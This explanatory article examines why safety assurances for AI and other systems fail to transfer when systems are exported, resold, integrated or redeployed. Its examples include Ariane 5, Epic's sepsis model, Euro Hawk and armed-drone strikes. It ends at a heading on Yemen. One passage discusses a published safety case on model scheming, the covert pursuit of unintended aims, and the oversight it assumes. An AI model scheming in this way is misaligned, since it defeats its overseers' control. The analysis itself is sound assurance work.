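# Safety assurances that do not transfer when AI systems are resold or redeployed

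## What is a safety assurance, and what does it depend on?

A safety assurance is a justified claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, by stated users, under stated conditions. Buyers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems rely on such claims, whether they are buying an armed drone, a network of surveillance cameras or a language model. A vendor typically tests the system, writes rules for its use and configures its safety settings for one customer. The vendor may then export the system, the first customer may pass it on, or another company may build it into a larger product and sell that. Any such handover, by sale, export, licence or download, is a transfer. The new holder has its own staff and its own view of whom it may watch or attack, and some of what made the original claim true may not have transferred with the system.

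Spelled out, an assurance is a conditional. If operators O use system S, in configuration K, for task T, under rules R, then a named harm H stays below a named level L. In symbols:

P(H | S, K, O, T, R) < L

The left side is the probability of the harm given everything after the bar. T covers the task, the place where the system will be used and the people it will meet. The context of use consists of the task, place, population, operators, rules and configuration.

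If a safety claim is conditional on who operates the system, it stops applying when a buyer brings in different operators, though it doesn't become false. The vendor can still honestly quote the original test result, but the harm might now be rarer than before or ten times as common, and nobody knows which until somebody checks.

Official definitions include the same condition. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that an AI system will do its job without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". Once a force has fielded the system, the assurance lasts only as long as the system stays within that scope, it still works and its risks remain acceptable.

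The level L matters as much as the conditions, and vendors often leave it out. Safety engineers express it in numbers. At the lowest of the four standard "safety integrity levels", a protective function may fail on 1% to 10% of the occasions that call for it; at the highest, on 0.001% to 0.01%. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, criticize AI developers for promising that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a figure or defining catastrophe. Nobody can test a claim that vague, either before a sale or after it.

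### The safety case

A safety case sets out the reasoning behind an assurance. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and aerospace, railways and defence adopted it later. The UK Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

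A safety case consists of a top-level claim, an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, evidence for each of those, and the assumptions on which the whole case depends. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, gives the example of an industrial press, where the top-level claim is that the control logic has no faults. One line of argument addresses the safety requirements, and another addresses the known software hazards. One of the smaller claims is that only a component failure can make the press close unexpectedly once it is past the point where it can still stop. A fault analysis and a set of test results support that claim. Kelly had reviewed safety cases with hundreds of pages of such analysis and hardly any explanation of why it showed that the system was safe, and he insists that a case needs both evidence and argument.

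He is just as firm about assumptions, writing that "context-free safety is impossible to argue." He illustrates this with the challenge of arguing that a house brick is safe. The case must therefore state its limits, including the version of the system, its expected lifetime, its boundaries with other systems and any threats it leaves out, such as sabotage. In the diagrams that many engineers use for these arguments, context has its own symbol, which they attach to the claims that need it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* guidance describes arguing that System A is safe given that System B is in a certain configuration. If a buyer takes A without B, that condition no longer holds and the case is incomplete.

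### What the vendor hands over

Take an invented example. A vendor builds software that analyses video from railway platforms and flags people who look as if they might step onto the track. The first customer is the railway in the vendor's own country, where guards look at every flag on a screen before anyone walks over. The harm in question is a guard stopping a passenger who was doing nothing of the kind, and the railway wants fewer than one such stop per 50,000 passengers. In a trial with two million passengers the software wrongly flags 400. The guards dismiss 95% of those flags at the screen and wrongly stop the other 20 people:

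1/5,000 × 1/20 = 1/100,000

The railway has its assurance because the rate is comfortably below the limit. But the software provides only the first factor, and the second comes from the guards. Without them, the rate would be ten times the limit.

The vendor has supplied *test evidence* (the trial report), *rules of use* and *safety settings*. The rules require a guard to review each flag and forbid anyone to identify passengers by name. The settings are a confidence threshold for raising a flag, an approval step that holds each flag until a guard clears it, and a block on the software's face-matching function.

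The evidence stops being relevant when the system moves, because the report is still true of those platforms but a different buyer can learn little from it about a different place. The rules stop being binding. At the railway they are staff orders enforced by a supervisor, but elsewhere they may be contract terms or just a PDF. The settings can be changed by anyone with administrator access. One failure can also cause another. If a buyer switches off the approval step, the one-in-100,000 figure becomes worthless even though the report hasn't changed.

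The vendor's rules can also conflict with the buyer's own doctrine and rules of engagement. Doctrine is an organisation's settled way of operating, including whom it treats as a legitimate target. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff describe their joint doctrine as official advice and leave the final judgment to the commander. Rules of engagement, by contrast, are orders that set when, against whom and with what approval troops may use force. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) explains that they also define "positive identification" and "hostile intent" for a given operation. Two armies can both respect the law of war and still set these rules differently. If a vendor tunes a targeting aid to one army's rules, another army that uses it gets thresholds and approval steps designed for someone else's orders. Police forces have their own doctrine too, and one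 force may treat a passenger as a suspect when another would treat the same passenger as someone in distress.

Training a language model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Some developers keep the weights on their own computers and sell access. Others publish them, making an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and change. Each download transfers the model to a new holder, though the developer may never learn who that is. Any filters the developer runs around its own copy are not transferred unless the developer publishes them too and the new holder installs them. The model may also be fine-tuned, which means training it further on new data, usually to suit it to a new job. Fine-tuning changes the weights and may therefore change any cautious behavior the developer trained into the model.

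### Five ways to leave the context of use

The camera system's first *export* is to a city police force abroad. The trial report, the rules and the settings all transfer intact, but the report describes different platforms and passengers, and error rates can shift with both. The guards do not move with the system. Police officers may also dismiss 95% of wrong flags, but the guards managed it partly because they recognised the regulars, which nobody had documented. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) describes a chemical company that moved its monitoring into a central control room and got less control than it expected. Its experienced operators had been catching problems by smell and sound as they walked through the plant. Such knowledge belongs to O in the formula and is rarely documented. The rules of use are now contract terms that the vendor has to enforce from another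 country.

Two years later, the police give a dozen units to a neighbouring state's border guard. This is a *retransfer*, a handover by the first buyer to a third party. The border guard never signed the vendor's contract, so the rules bind it only if the contract had a flow-down clause and the police honoured it. Such a clause obliges each holder to pass the same restrictions to the next. The units arrive with the settings the police left. If the police had switched off the approval step, the border guard may well assume that is the factory default. The trial report may well not arrive with the units.

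*Integration by a reseller* can cause harm even if no one changes the original software. Suppose a security firm licenses the system and builds it into stadium gates, so that a flag locks the turnstile. The threshold is the same as before, but the gate locks at once, with no screen or guard in between, so the factor of 1/20 no longer applies. Both companies acted sensibly by their own standards. Shaw recalls a 1995 account of engineers who assembled a system from parts designed for reuse and found that several of the parts were each built to control the program's main loop. The parts' developers had documented them in good faith but did not know which details would conflict. The documentation gap was even wider for AI parts. Shadab (2020), in *Towards an Interface Description Template for Reusing AI-enabled Systems*, found no framework for choosing what information a new user needs and began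 drafting one, modeled on Google's model card, a document that states a model's intended uses, tests and known limits.

*Redeployment by the same owner* is the easiest to miss, because no contract or delivery prompts anyone to check. The home railway moves some of its cameras to the square outside the station on the day of a demonstration. The guards and settings are the same, and the railway's rules still apply, but they were written for platforms and don't cover watching protesters. Nobody has tested the software on a crowd in a square, so the earlier evidence no longer supports the assurance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires teams to analyse and mitigate such differences between the test environment and the final one, even when the AI only moves to a system with different hardware or inputs. An assurance can also lapse while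 the system stays where it is. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into use, because the data shift or adversaries adapt.

The last case is *modification followed by redistribution*. A contractor for the border guard fine-tunes the software on footage from crossings, so that it flags people who seem nervous, and gives copies to three other agencies. The railway's trial report now describes different software with the same name. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that a retrained weapon is no longer the system that passed legal review, so the duty to review should arise again. Testing only the new behaviour is not enough. The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of old and new behaviour after retraining, partly because of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns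 new ones. The copies also carry the contractor's settings and whichever rules the contractor thought to include. The three agencies may honestly believe they have the product that passed the railway trial.

### Lost, or never given

The railway had a safety assurance but lost it for the cameras in the square, because it moved the system beyond what the assurance covered. The police force abroad never had an assurance, because the trial supported a claim only about the railway, and buying the software did not extend that claim to anyone else.

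A buyer could easily mistake one situation for the other. Google DeepMind, for example, published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 model concerning scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, asked whether an invented robotics firm could rely on it when giving a Gemini coding agent access to its product software, and concluded that it could not. The case covered deployment inside Google, where the developer could assume good oversight, but they note that "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". The case also ruled out only "severe" harm, which the reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while the robotics firm wanted losses below $10 million. Several objections also remained open. The firm is fictional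 and the exercise was small, but any customer relying on the published case could run into the same mismatch.

Arms sellers blur the same distinction when they call a product "battle-tested". The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours a moratorium on military AI, reports that Israeli start-ups hope to export AI weapons on that basis. Even an excellent record shows only how the product performed with one army's operators and rules in one war.

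The distinction changes what the holder should do next. The railway can go back to its old safety case, list what changed between the platform and the square, and retest the parts those changes affect. The police force has no safety case of its own to update, so somebody has to build one for its officers and its streets, using the vendor's evidence where it fits.

In principle, a vendor could offer an assurance that holds for every customer, because a model that cannot do something cannot do it for anyone. Barrett and colleagues think a genuine inability case would be very useful to buyers, though they expect such arguments to fail for the most capable models as abilities grow. Khlaaf and West are more sceptical of general claims, and point out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, never vehicles in general. The two positions seem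 right about different harms. Large-scale scheming takes considerable skill, so a limit on a model's skill would limit scheming everywhere, but it would not stop the model from wrongly flagging a passenger, which takes no skill.

Industrial components are the better precedent for ordinary errors. Makers of safety-related parts for factories, cars and railways state in writing the conditions under which their safety claims hold and the duties of whoever installs the part. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. They report that developers of the most advanced models do not currently offer their customers such safety cases, so each customer has to work out its own.

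## Why does a vendor's test evidence stop applying in a new setting?

A customer that has to build its own safety case will usually start from the vendor's test report. The error rates in that report may be wrong in the new setting if the inputs, the share of true cases, the staff and their alarm thresholds, or the surrounding equipment differ.

### Inputs outside the tested range

The best-documented example is the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, which broke up 39 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traced the loss to software reused almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way.

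The software ran the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that an Ariane 4 crew could quickly restart a halted countdown. Crews had used that feature once, in 1989. The function served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the project kept it so that both rockets would share software.

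The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into an integer format with a fixed upper limit. Engineers had found seven variables that might overflow and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to save computing capacity, because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4, the number related to horizontal velocity could not reach the limit. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. At 36.7 seconds the number exceeded the limit, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, running identical software on the same input, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed them as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

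The supplier tested the unit against environmental stresses beyond anything expected on Ariane 5. But the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. In 1992 the project also decided to use a simulation of the unit, rather than the unit itself, in the full flight simulations. According to Lions, a ground test with a turntable and artificial acceleration signals would have exposed the fault. The board also criticised the specification for omitting the software's operating limits, and wanted a statement of such limits to be mandatory for all mission-critical equipment.

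Ariane 5 is an unusually simple case because an engineer could have compared one number with one limit on paper. A machine-learning model has no corresponding limit that anyone can look up. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how quickly such models can lose accuracy outside their training data, sometimes because of differences that a person would consider irrelevant. In one of its scenarios, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

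In another of their scenarios, a less obvious one, developers train a weapon on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it after each trial. The adjustments gradually fit the weapon to the trial site, and it may then do worse in the tropics even though its training data included them. These cases are hypothetical, but they suggest that a buyer should ask where the vendor tested a system as well as what data it was trained on.

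### The same detector among fewer true cases

Even if a detector works exactly as well in the new place as in the old one, its alarms can become far less trustworthy. Suppose it catches 95% of true cases and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. If a share p of the people it sees are true cases, then the share of its flags that are right is:

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p))

Here is the same detector in two places, with 100,000 people passing through each.

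| | 10% are true cases | 0.1% are true cases |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 9,500 | 95 |
| Wrong flags | 1,800 | 1,998 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 84% | about 4.5% |

In the second setting, the number of wrong flags hardly changes, but nearly all the correct ones disappear. Staff in the first setting learn that about five in six flags are right. In the second, about 21 in 22 are wrong, and staff who have read the vendor's report may treat 21 innocent people as suspects for every real case. For 84% of flags to be right again, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.018%, roughly 110 times lower. Raising the alarm threshold would bring the share of correct flags part of the way back up, but the detector would miss more true cases.

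A drop of this size is likely whenever a system is tested on people already under suspicion and then used on the general public. For example, a border agency might test a forged-passport detector at the desk where officers send travellers they suspect, then install it at every gate.

If the 95% and the 2% still hold, the buyer can fix the problem with a decent estimate of p and simple arithmetic. It is harder to know whether they still hold, because the forgeries at the ordinary gates may be better made, which is how they got past the officers.

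### Thresholds, definitions and staff

Hospitals provide much better public data on this than armies or police forces do. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US vendor of electronic health records, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

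Epic reported an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation (a test by people other than the developer, on patients from elsewhere) of a sepsis prediction model. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the university's own hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. About 7% had developed sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. An alert was right 12% of the time,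 so clinicians would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

Much of the gap between the claimed and measured accuracy came from a disagreement about what counts as a correct prediction, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but answered a less useful question. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company had built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, but a large sample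 doesn't make the results apply to a hospital that defines sepsis differently.

The Michigan result therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change of definition. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), which gathered the published tests of Epic's models, provides better evidence on the effect of the hospital itself. One of those studies tested the sepsis model on about 807,000 encounters at nine hospitals in a single US network and found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worst at the two hospitals with the most sepsis, where about 12% of patients had it and the model was barely better than chance. The pooled AUROC across all three studies of the sepsis model was 0.65.

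These figures no longer describe Epic's current product. In 2022 the company released a second version that uses a different kind of model and that each hospital can tune on its own past patients, so the model can differ between hospitals as well as the setting. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version at four US health systems, using 227,091 encounters from the period just after each one switched to it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the second version performed better than the first at every site. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

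Epic's accuracy figure held up well this time, but no hospital could safely have copied another's settings. For each hospital, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
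| Other patients wrongly flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with MetroHealth's threshold of 35, and MetroHealth's staff would have had more alerts to handle with Michigan's threshold of 14. The base-rate effect appears here too. MetroHealth wrongly flagged patients without sepsis at only a third of Oregon's rate, yet a smaller share of its flags were correct because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

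Hospitals also differ in how fast staff draw and process blood, and this affects which patients the accuracy figure covers. In a patient's first hour, the model gives no reliable score without a blood count, so the study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before that result came back. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan.

Wong and colleagues point out a weakness in their design. They collected their data after the alerts had gone live, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which count towards the study's definition of sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates did not rise after the switch to the new version, which is some reassurance, and each site had already been using alerts from the older one. The researchers still recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients.

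### Different equipment, and missing paperwork

A system's safety can also depend on equipment that the vendor never sold. Germany's Euro Hawk combined the Global Hawk, an American high-altitude surveillance drone, with a German module for intercepting signals. The government ordered it in January 2007 and cancelled it in May 2013, mainly because it could not get the drone certified to fly among civil air traffic.

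The plans for the drone included no automatic anti-collision system. Instead, a control centre on the ground was to monitor flight safety, according to the defence news site DefenceTalk. This is reasonable in restricted airspace, where there is little to collide with, and the drone's temporary permit allowed it to take off and land only there. In ordinary European airspace, it would have shared the sky with airliners and relied much more on its radio link to the ground for safety. That link had failed for several minutes on the drone's first flight to Bavaria in 2011.

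Germany also lacked the evidence to prove the aircraft safe under its own rules. Construction documents were missing for some 120 components, according to the German broadcaster DW's timeline, *Chronicle*. In *Euro Hawk - Bei komplexen Projekten rächen sich frühe Fehler spät*, a statement from the FDP, then a governing party, Spatz blamed the American partners' inability to supply some of the records and US rules that barred them from sending others. The contract also let the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, refuse to disclose information to third parties. OSW (2013), a Polish research centre, reports that the ministry limited the federal auditors' access to the files on that ground.

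Late in 2011 the ministry learned that flight permits would cost another €500 million to €600 million. AIN's *Germany Cancels Euro Hawk UAV Order* (2013) gives the planned budget for the whole fleet as €1.2 billion and quotes a senior official as saying, "The demonstrator could not be certified." German media put the money already spent at €508 million, while *Konsequenzen aus dem Rüstungsprojekt „Euro Hawk“* (2014), by the opposition politicians Keul, Brugger and colleagues, puts it at up to €668 million.

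A certifier needs to know why an aircraft is safe, and nobody could supply enough of that information for Northrop Grumman's Euro Hawk drone. The drone may have been safe, and officials regarded a six-hour test flight over Germany in early 2013 as a success. When Germany later considered the company's Triton drone, Northrop Grumman reportedly promised to release the kind of documents that the US government had previously kept secret, according to *Beschaffung der hochfliegenden Spionagedrohne Triton durch die Bundeswehr*, a Bundestag parliamentary question about the purchase. Buyers of AI targeting systems may face a similar problem because, according to the AI Now Institute, only the providers know the details of how such systems have performed in evaluations.

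### What a retest costs

The obvious answer is to test again in the new place. A simple rule gives the minimum size of such a test when the buyer hopes to see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A bound of 1% therefore takes 300 trials without a failure, and a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a 1% bound then takes around 475 trials.

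The railway in the earlier example wanted fewer than one wrongful stop per 50,000 passengers. If the police force abroad wants the same limit, it needs a trial of at least 150,000 passengers without a single wrongful stop. But even if the system and the officers are exactly as good as they were at home, where the rate was one in 100,000, a trial of 150,000 passengers would produce at least one wrongful stop about 78% of the time. The force would then reject a system whose true rate is half the limit. With a million passengers, it could allow up to 12 wrongful stops, and an equally good system would pass about four times in five.

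The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and both assumptions are easy to break. Epic's second model produced a median of 93 scores per patient at Michigan. Counting each score as a trial would make the sample look enormous, but one patient's scores rise and fall together, so 93 of them provide far less evidence than 93 independent trials. Thousands of video frames from one afternoon on one platform have the same problem. Even 3,000 independent daytime trials give no bound on the failure rate at night, because they don't represent night conditions. A buyer that wants a separate 1% bound for each combination of day or night and summer or winter needs four sets of 300 trials.

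Rare events make testing harder. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of true cases, a tester needs 300 true cases, and the detector must catch every one. If 0.1% of people are true cases, the tester has to screen about 300,000 people, and someone has to determine independently which of them are true cases.

Hospitals can do this because they already keep records. Emory collected 54,420 encounters in two months, and the researchers used the records to identify who had developed sepsis. A border force has no comparable record of the smugglers it failed to notice. An army can stage trials on a range, but it has to guess how a future enemy will paint, hide or move its vehicles, and even many trials won't help much if the guess is wrong.

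### What does carry over

Not every change of setting cancels all earlier evidence. If it did, nobody could buy a standard part. Engineers routinely reuse evidence about components, and they are usually right to.

Evidence about physical reliability carries over if the part is the same, its failures depend only on stresses that the tests measured, such as heat or vibration, and the new setting stays within the tested range. The hardware in Ariane 5's inertial units met all three conditions, so its tests had been good evidence. The board found nothing wrong with the units' resistance to weather, noise or vibration, and the hardware in both was still working when their software shut them down. But the software's clean record on Ariane 4 was not good evidence for Ariane 5. Lions warns of the "definite risk" in treating previous use, or tests of the unit by itself, as proof that it would work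 in the new rocket.

A spare protects well against random hardware faults. If two units each fail at random once in 1,000 flights, both will fail on the same flight about once in a million. Software doesn't wear out like hardware, but two copies of the same program given the same input will make the same mistake. The Ariane designers had planned for random hardware faults, and their spare didn't help because it had already shut down when they needed it.

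Only some of a vendor's performance statistics hold up in new settings. Epic sells a deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient on a ward will need intensive care or die. Patel and colleagues pooled results from 15 patient groups, covering 542,983 encounters, and got an AUROC of 0.79, close to Epic's 0.80. For Epic's end-of-life index, they got 0.76 against the company's 0.89. A hospital that had only Epic's figures would have had little reason to trust one more than the other. Even the deterioration index's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 between groups, so an average that holds across the country may still be wrong for a particular ward.

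The police force abroad could therefore accept the vendor's data on how often the cameras break down, provided its stations are no hotter or dustier than those in the trial. It could treat the false-flag rate as a first guess and check it on its own platforms. It would have to measure from scratch how often its officers dismiss a wrong flag.

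## What happens to rules of engagement when armed drones are exported?

An air force that buys an armed drone is in much the same position as that police force. The drone comes with test data, but most of the protection for civilians comes from work that people do before and after the crew fires, and the seller doesn't supply those people.

The best-known armed drone export, Turkey's Bayraktar TB2, is a medium-altitude, long-endurance aircraft. A ground crew flies it remotely, watches its video, fires small guided bombs and lands it for the next mission. People choose the targets, so a bad strike usually results from their rules and judgment rather than from software.

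### Six safeguards, mostly outside the aircraft

Suppose a drone crew sees a dozen men standing beside two pickup trucks at night. The rules of engagement contain a *target definition*, which sets out whom the crew may attack, such as members of a named armed group or anyone carrying a weapon in a certain area. An *identification standard* sets how sure the crew must be that these men fit the definition, and whether video alone is enough. Analysts then make a *collateral-damage estimate*, a prediction of how many civilians the blast would reach given the bomb, the nearby buildings and the time of day. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, the crew must pick a smaller weapon, wait for the men to drive off or ask a more senior officer.

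Somebody also checks the location against a *no-strike list* of protected sites such as hospitals, schools and aid warehouses. The *approval chain* determines who may order the strike and whether a lawyer reviews it first. Afterwards, an *investigation* establishes who died and, if the force wants to improve, leads to changes in the other five.

| Safeguard | What the aircraft can contribute | What the force has to supply |
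|---|---|---|
| Target definition | Nothing | Orders saying whom crews may attack |
| Identification standard | Many hours of video, by day and night | The required certainty, other intelligence, trained analysts |
| Collateral-damage estimate | A small, accurate bomb | A method, data on buildings and people, a ceiling |
| No-strike list | A map display, if someone loads the list | Current coordinates |
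| Approval chain | A live feed for commanders | Commanders and lawyers who can refuse |
| Investigation | Recorded video | People who will question survivors and publish the answer |

The middle column mostly describes a camera. An export contract delivers the system (S in the earlier formula) and perhaps some of its configuration (K). The buyer uses the operators (O) and rules (R) it already has. An export licence may forbid unlawful strikes, but it won't specify how long a lieutenant should watch a truck before a strike.

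These six checks also depend on one another. If an analyst wrongly decides that a gathering consists of militants, the collateral-damage estimate will be zero civilians, and the commander will receive a request that shows no sign of the error. Adding more officers who accept the analyst's identification does not protect against this mistake, just as Ariane 5's backup unit gave no protection because it ran the same software as the primary.

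### The record in six African states

Between 2001 and 2015 the United States, Britain and Israel were almost the only users of armed medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones. The United States and Israel largely held back from exporting them, according to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, and China and Turkey became the main suppliers. By early 2025, 48 states operated such drones, and 23 of them had bought their first from Turkey.

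Drone Wars UK, a British group that campaigns for tighter controls on drones, published the fullest count of civilian deaths from drone strikes in Africa, *Death on Delivery* (2025). It found that at least 943 civilians were killed in at least 50 incidents between November 2021 and November 2024, in Ethiopia, Mali, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Somalia and Sudan. Ethiopian government forces were responsible for 26 of the incidents and just over 490 of the deaths (The North Africa Post, *Surge in drone strikes across Africa leads to nearly 1,000 civilian deaths*). Five of the six states had the TB2, and several also flew Chinese Wing Loong II or Iranian Mohajer-6 drones.

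The researchers started from ACLED, a database of violent incidents that draws heavily on news reports. They kept entries that explicitly described a drone strike with civilian casualties. They included an "air strike" only if another source confirmed that a drone carried it out, and they dropped cases where accounts still conflicted. They then added press reports, human rights investigations and some posts on X, which they archived.

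This procedure almost certainly undercounts, because many of the strikes took place where few reporters can go. It also covers only strikes with civilian casualties, so neither the average of about 19 deaths per incident nor a larger count of such strikes would show how often a TB2 strike kills a civilian.

The link to a particular exporter is also weaker than it looks from the headline figure, because Drone Wars UK ties only a handful of the incidents to a specific model. One was a January 2022 strike that killed at least 56 people at a camp for displaced people in Dedebit, Ethiopia, where Human Rights Watch identified fragments of a Turkish-made bomb that the TB2 usually carries. Many other entries describe a "suspected" or "reported" strike by the national army, which is enough detail for a death toll, but an exporter can learn little from it about its own product.

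Drone strikes have hit a weekly market in Burkina Faso, a parents' meeting at an Ethiopian school, and a church on Christmas morning. Another strike killed 16 members of one family on their way home from a baptism. From several kilometres up, a market day and a gathering of fighters can both look like a crowd with vehicles. A force that accepts "large gathering in rebel territory" as identification will repeatedly mistake civilians for fighters, however sharp the video is. Some of these forces may also have known who was there and fired anyway, and the data don't show which strikes were mistakes.

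Governments that buy armed drones have responded differently to reports of civilian deaths. After a strike on a nursery school in Mekelle in August 2022, Ethiopia's government accused the Tigrayan rebels of staging the deaths. Mali's government described a vehicle in which 13 civilians reportedly died as a "terrorist pick-up", while Nigeria admitted a mistake.

### Tudun Biri

On 3 December 2023, a Nigerian army drone mistakenly struck a crowd twice in the village of Tudun Biri, in Kaduna state. The people had gathered for Mawlud, the festival of the Prophet Muhammad's birthday. At least 85 died and about 80 more were wounded. Other sources put the death toll at 120, 125 or 150.

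The error was probably in how the army identified its targets, not in how it defined them. The army was hunting the armed gangs that Nigerians call bandits, and no reading of its orders would have covered villagers at a festival. According to the army's account, troops on an aerial patrol saw a group of people and mistook their activity for that of bandits. This is identification by pattern, in which people who gather at night in an area where gangs operate are judged likely to be a gang. It requires no informant or intercepted call, and any night-time celebration in the district could have met the standard.

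Once the crew had made that judgment, a collateral-damage estimate could hardly have helped, because it would have counted the worshippers as the target. A no-strike list might not have helped either, because such lists hold fixed sites and this crowd gathered for only one evening. But Nigerian calendars list the date of Mawlud, and a call to the village head would have confirmed why people had gathered.

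The army has not disclosed who approved the attack. The second strike is the most damning detail, because the crew had time to look at what the first had done. Survivors said it hit people who had come to help. The army admitted responsibility within days, and in April 2024 the defence headquarters said that two of its personnel would face a court martial, which is more than most of the other incidents led to.

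The army did not attribute the strike to a fault in the drone. As far as anyone outside the army knows, the camera worked and the bombs landed where the crew aimed them. If a buyer had repeated all of the manufacturer's tests the day before, it would have learned nothing about the risk to Tudun Biri.

### Sudan

Sudan's war is now the worst case by a wide margin. The army and a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), have been fighting since April 2023. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), which carries a UN press release, reports that the UN Human Rights Office confirmed more than 2,230 civilian deaths from January to October 2026, more than 1,630 of them from drones. The office expects the real toll to be higher. It also documented at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities in the first half of the year.

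A separate UN fact-finding mission examined wreckage from strikes it attributed to the army and found components consistent with the Bayraktar Akinci, a Turkish drone larger than the TB2, according to Sudan Tribune's *Foreign support, deadly drone strikes in Sudan war* (2026). It also identified Yiha III loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target. The mission is still at an early stage of investigating who supplied the army.

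The mission has made more progress tracing the RSF's supplies. It found grounds to believe that a network of individuals and companies in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Chad, Libya and Somalia had supplied the group. Investigators matched equipment in RSF areas to systems that other countries had earlier exported to the UAE, which would make this a retransfer. But the matches that Sudan Tribune lists are howitzers, air-defence systems, radars and vehicles, so it is less clear how the RSF got its drones.

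Up to 2,000 Colombian contractors helped the RSF fly and maintain drones and other advanced weapons, and witnesses said some had trained for two months at a site in the UAE. So a weapon from one country may have reached a paramilitary group through a second country, with a crew from a third. It is hard to say whose rules of engagement such a crew follows, or which authority could discipline it.

Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* that the UAE denies arming the RSF and that Chad's ambassador called the allegations against his country false. Colombia said it opposed mercenary work and was taking steps against it. Both Sudanese forces have denied abuses in the past.

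Many of these people might have died even with better safeguards from the exporter. In Kalogi, in December 2025, an RSF drone hit a kindergarten, and further strikes hit the rescuers and then a rural hospital. Together the strikes killed 114 people, about 60 of them children. In March 2026 the army struck a teaching hospital in East Darfur twice on the first day of Eid al-Fitr, killing 70. The UN Human Rights Office identifies the targeting of civilians as a pattern of this war. An identification standard protects civilians only if the force is trying to avoid them; otherwise, a better camera and a more accurate bomb make its attacks more effective.

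### Yemen, where the supplier sent advice as well

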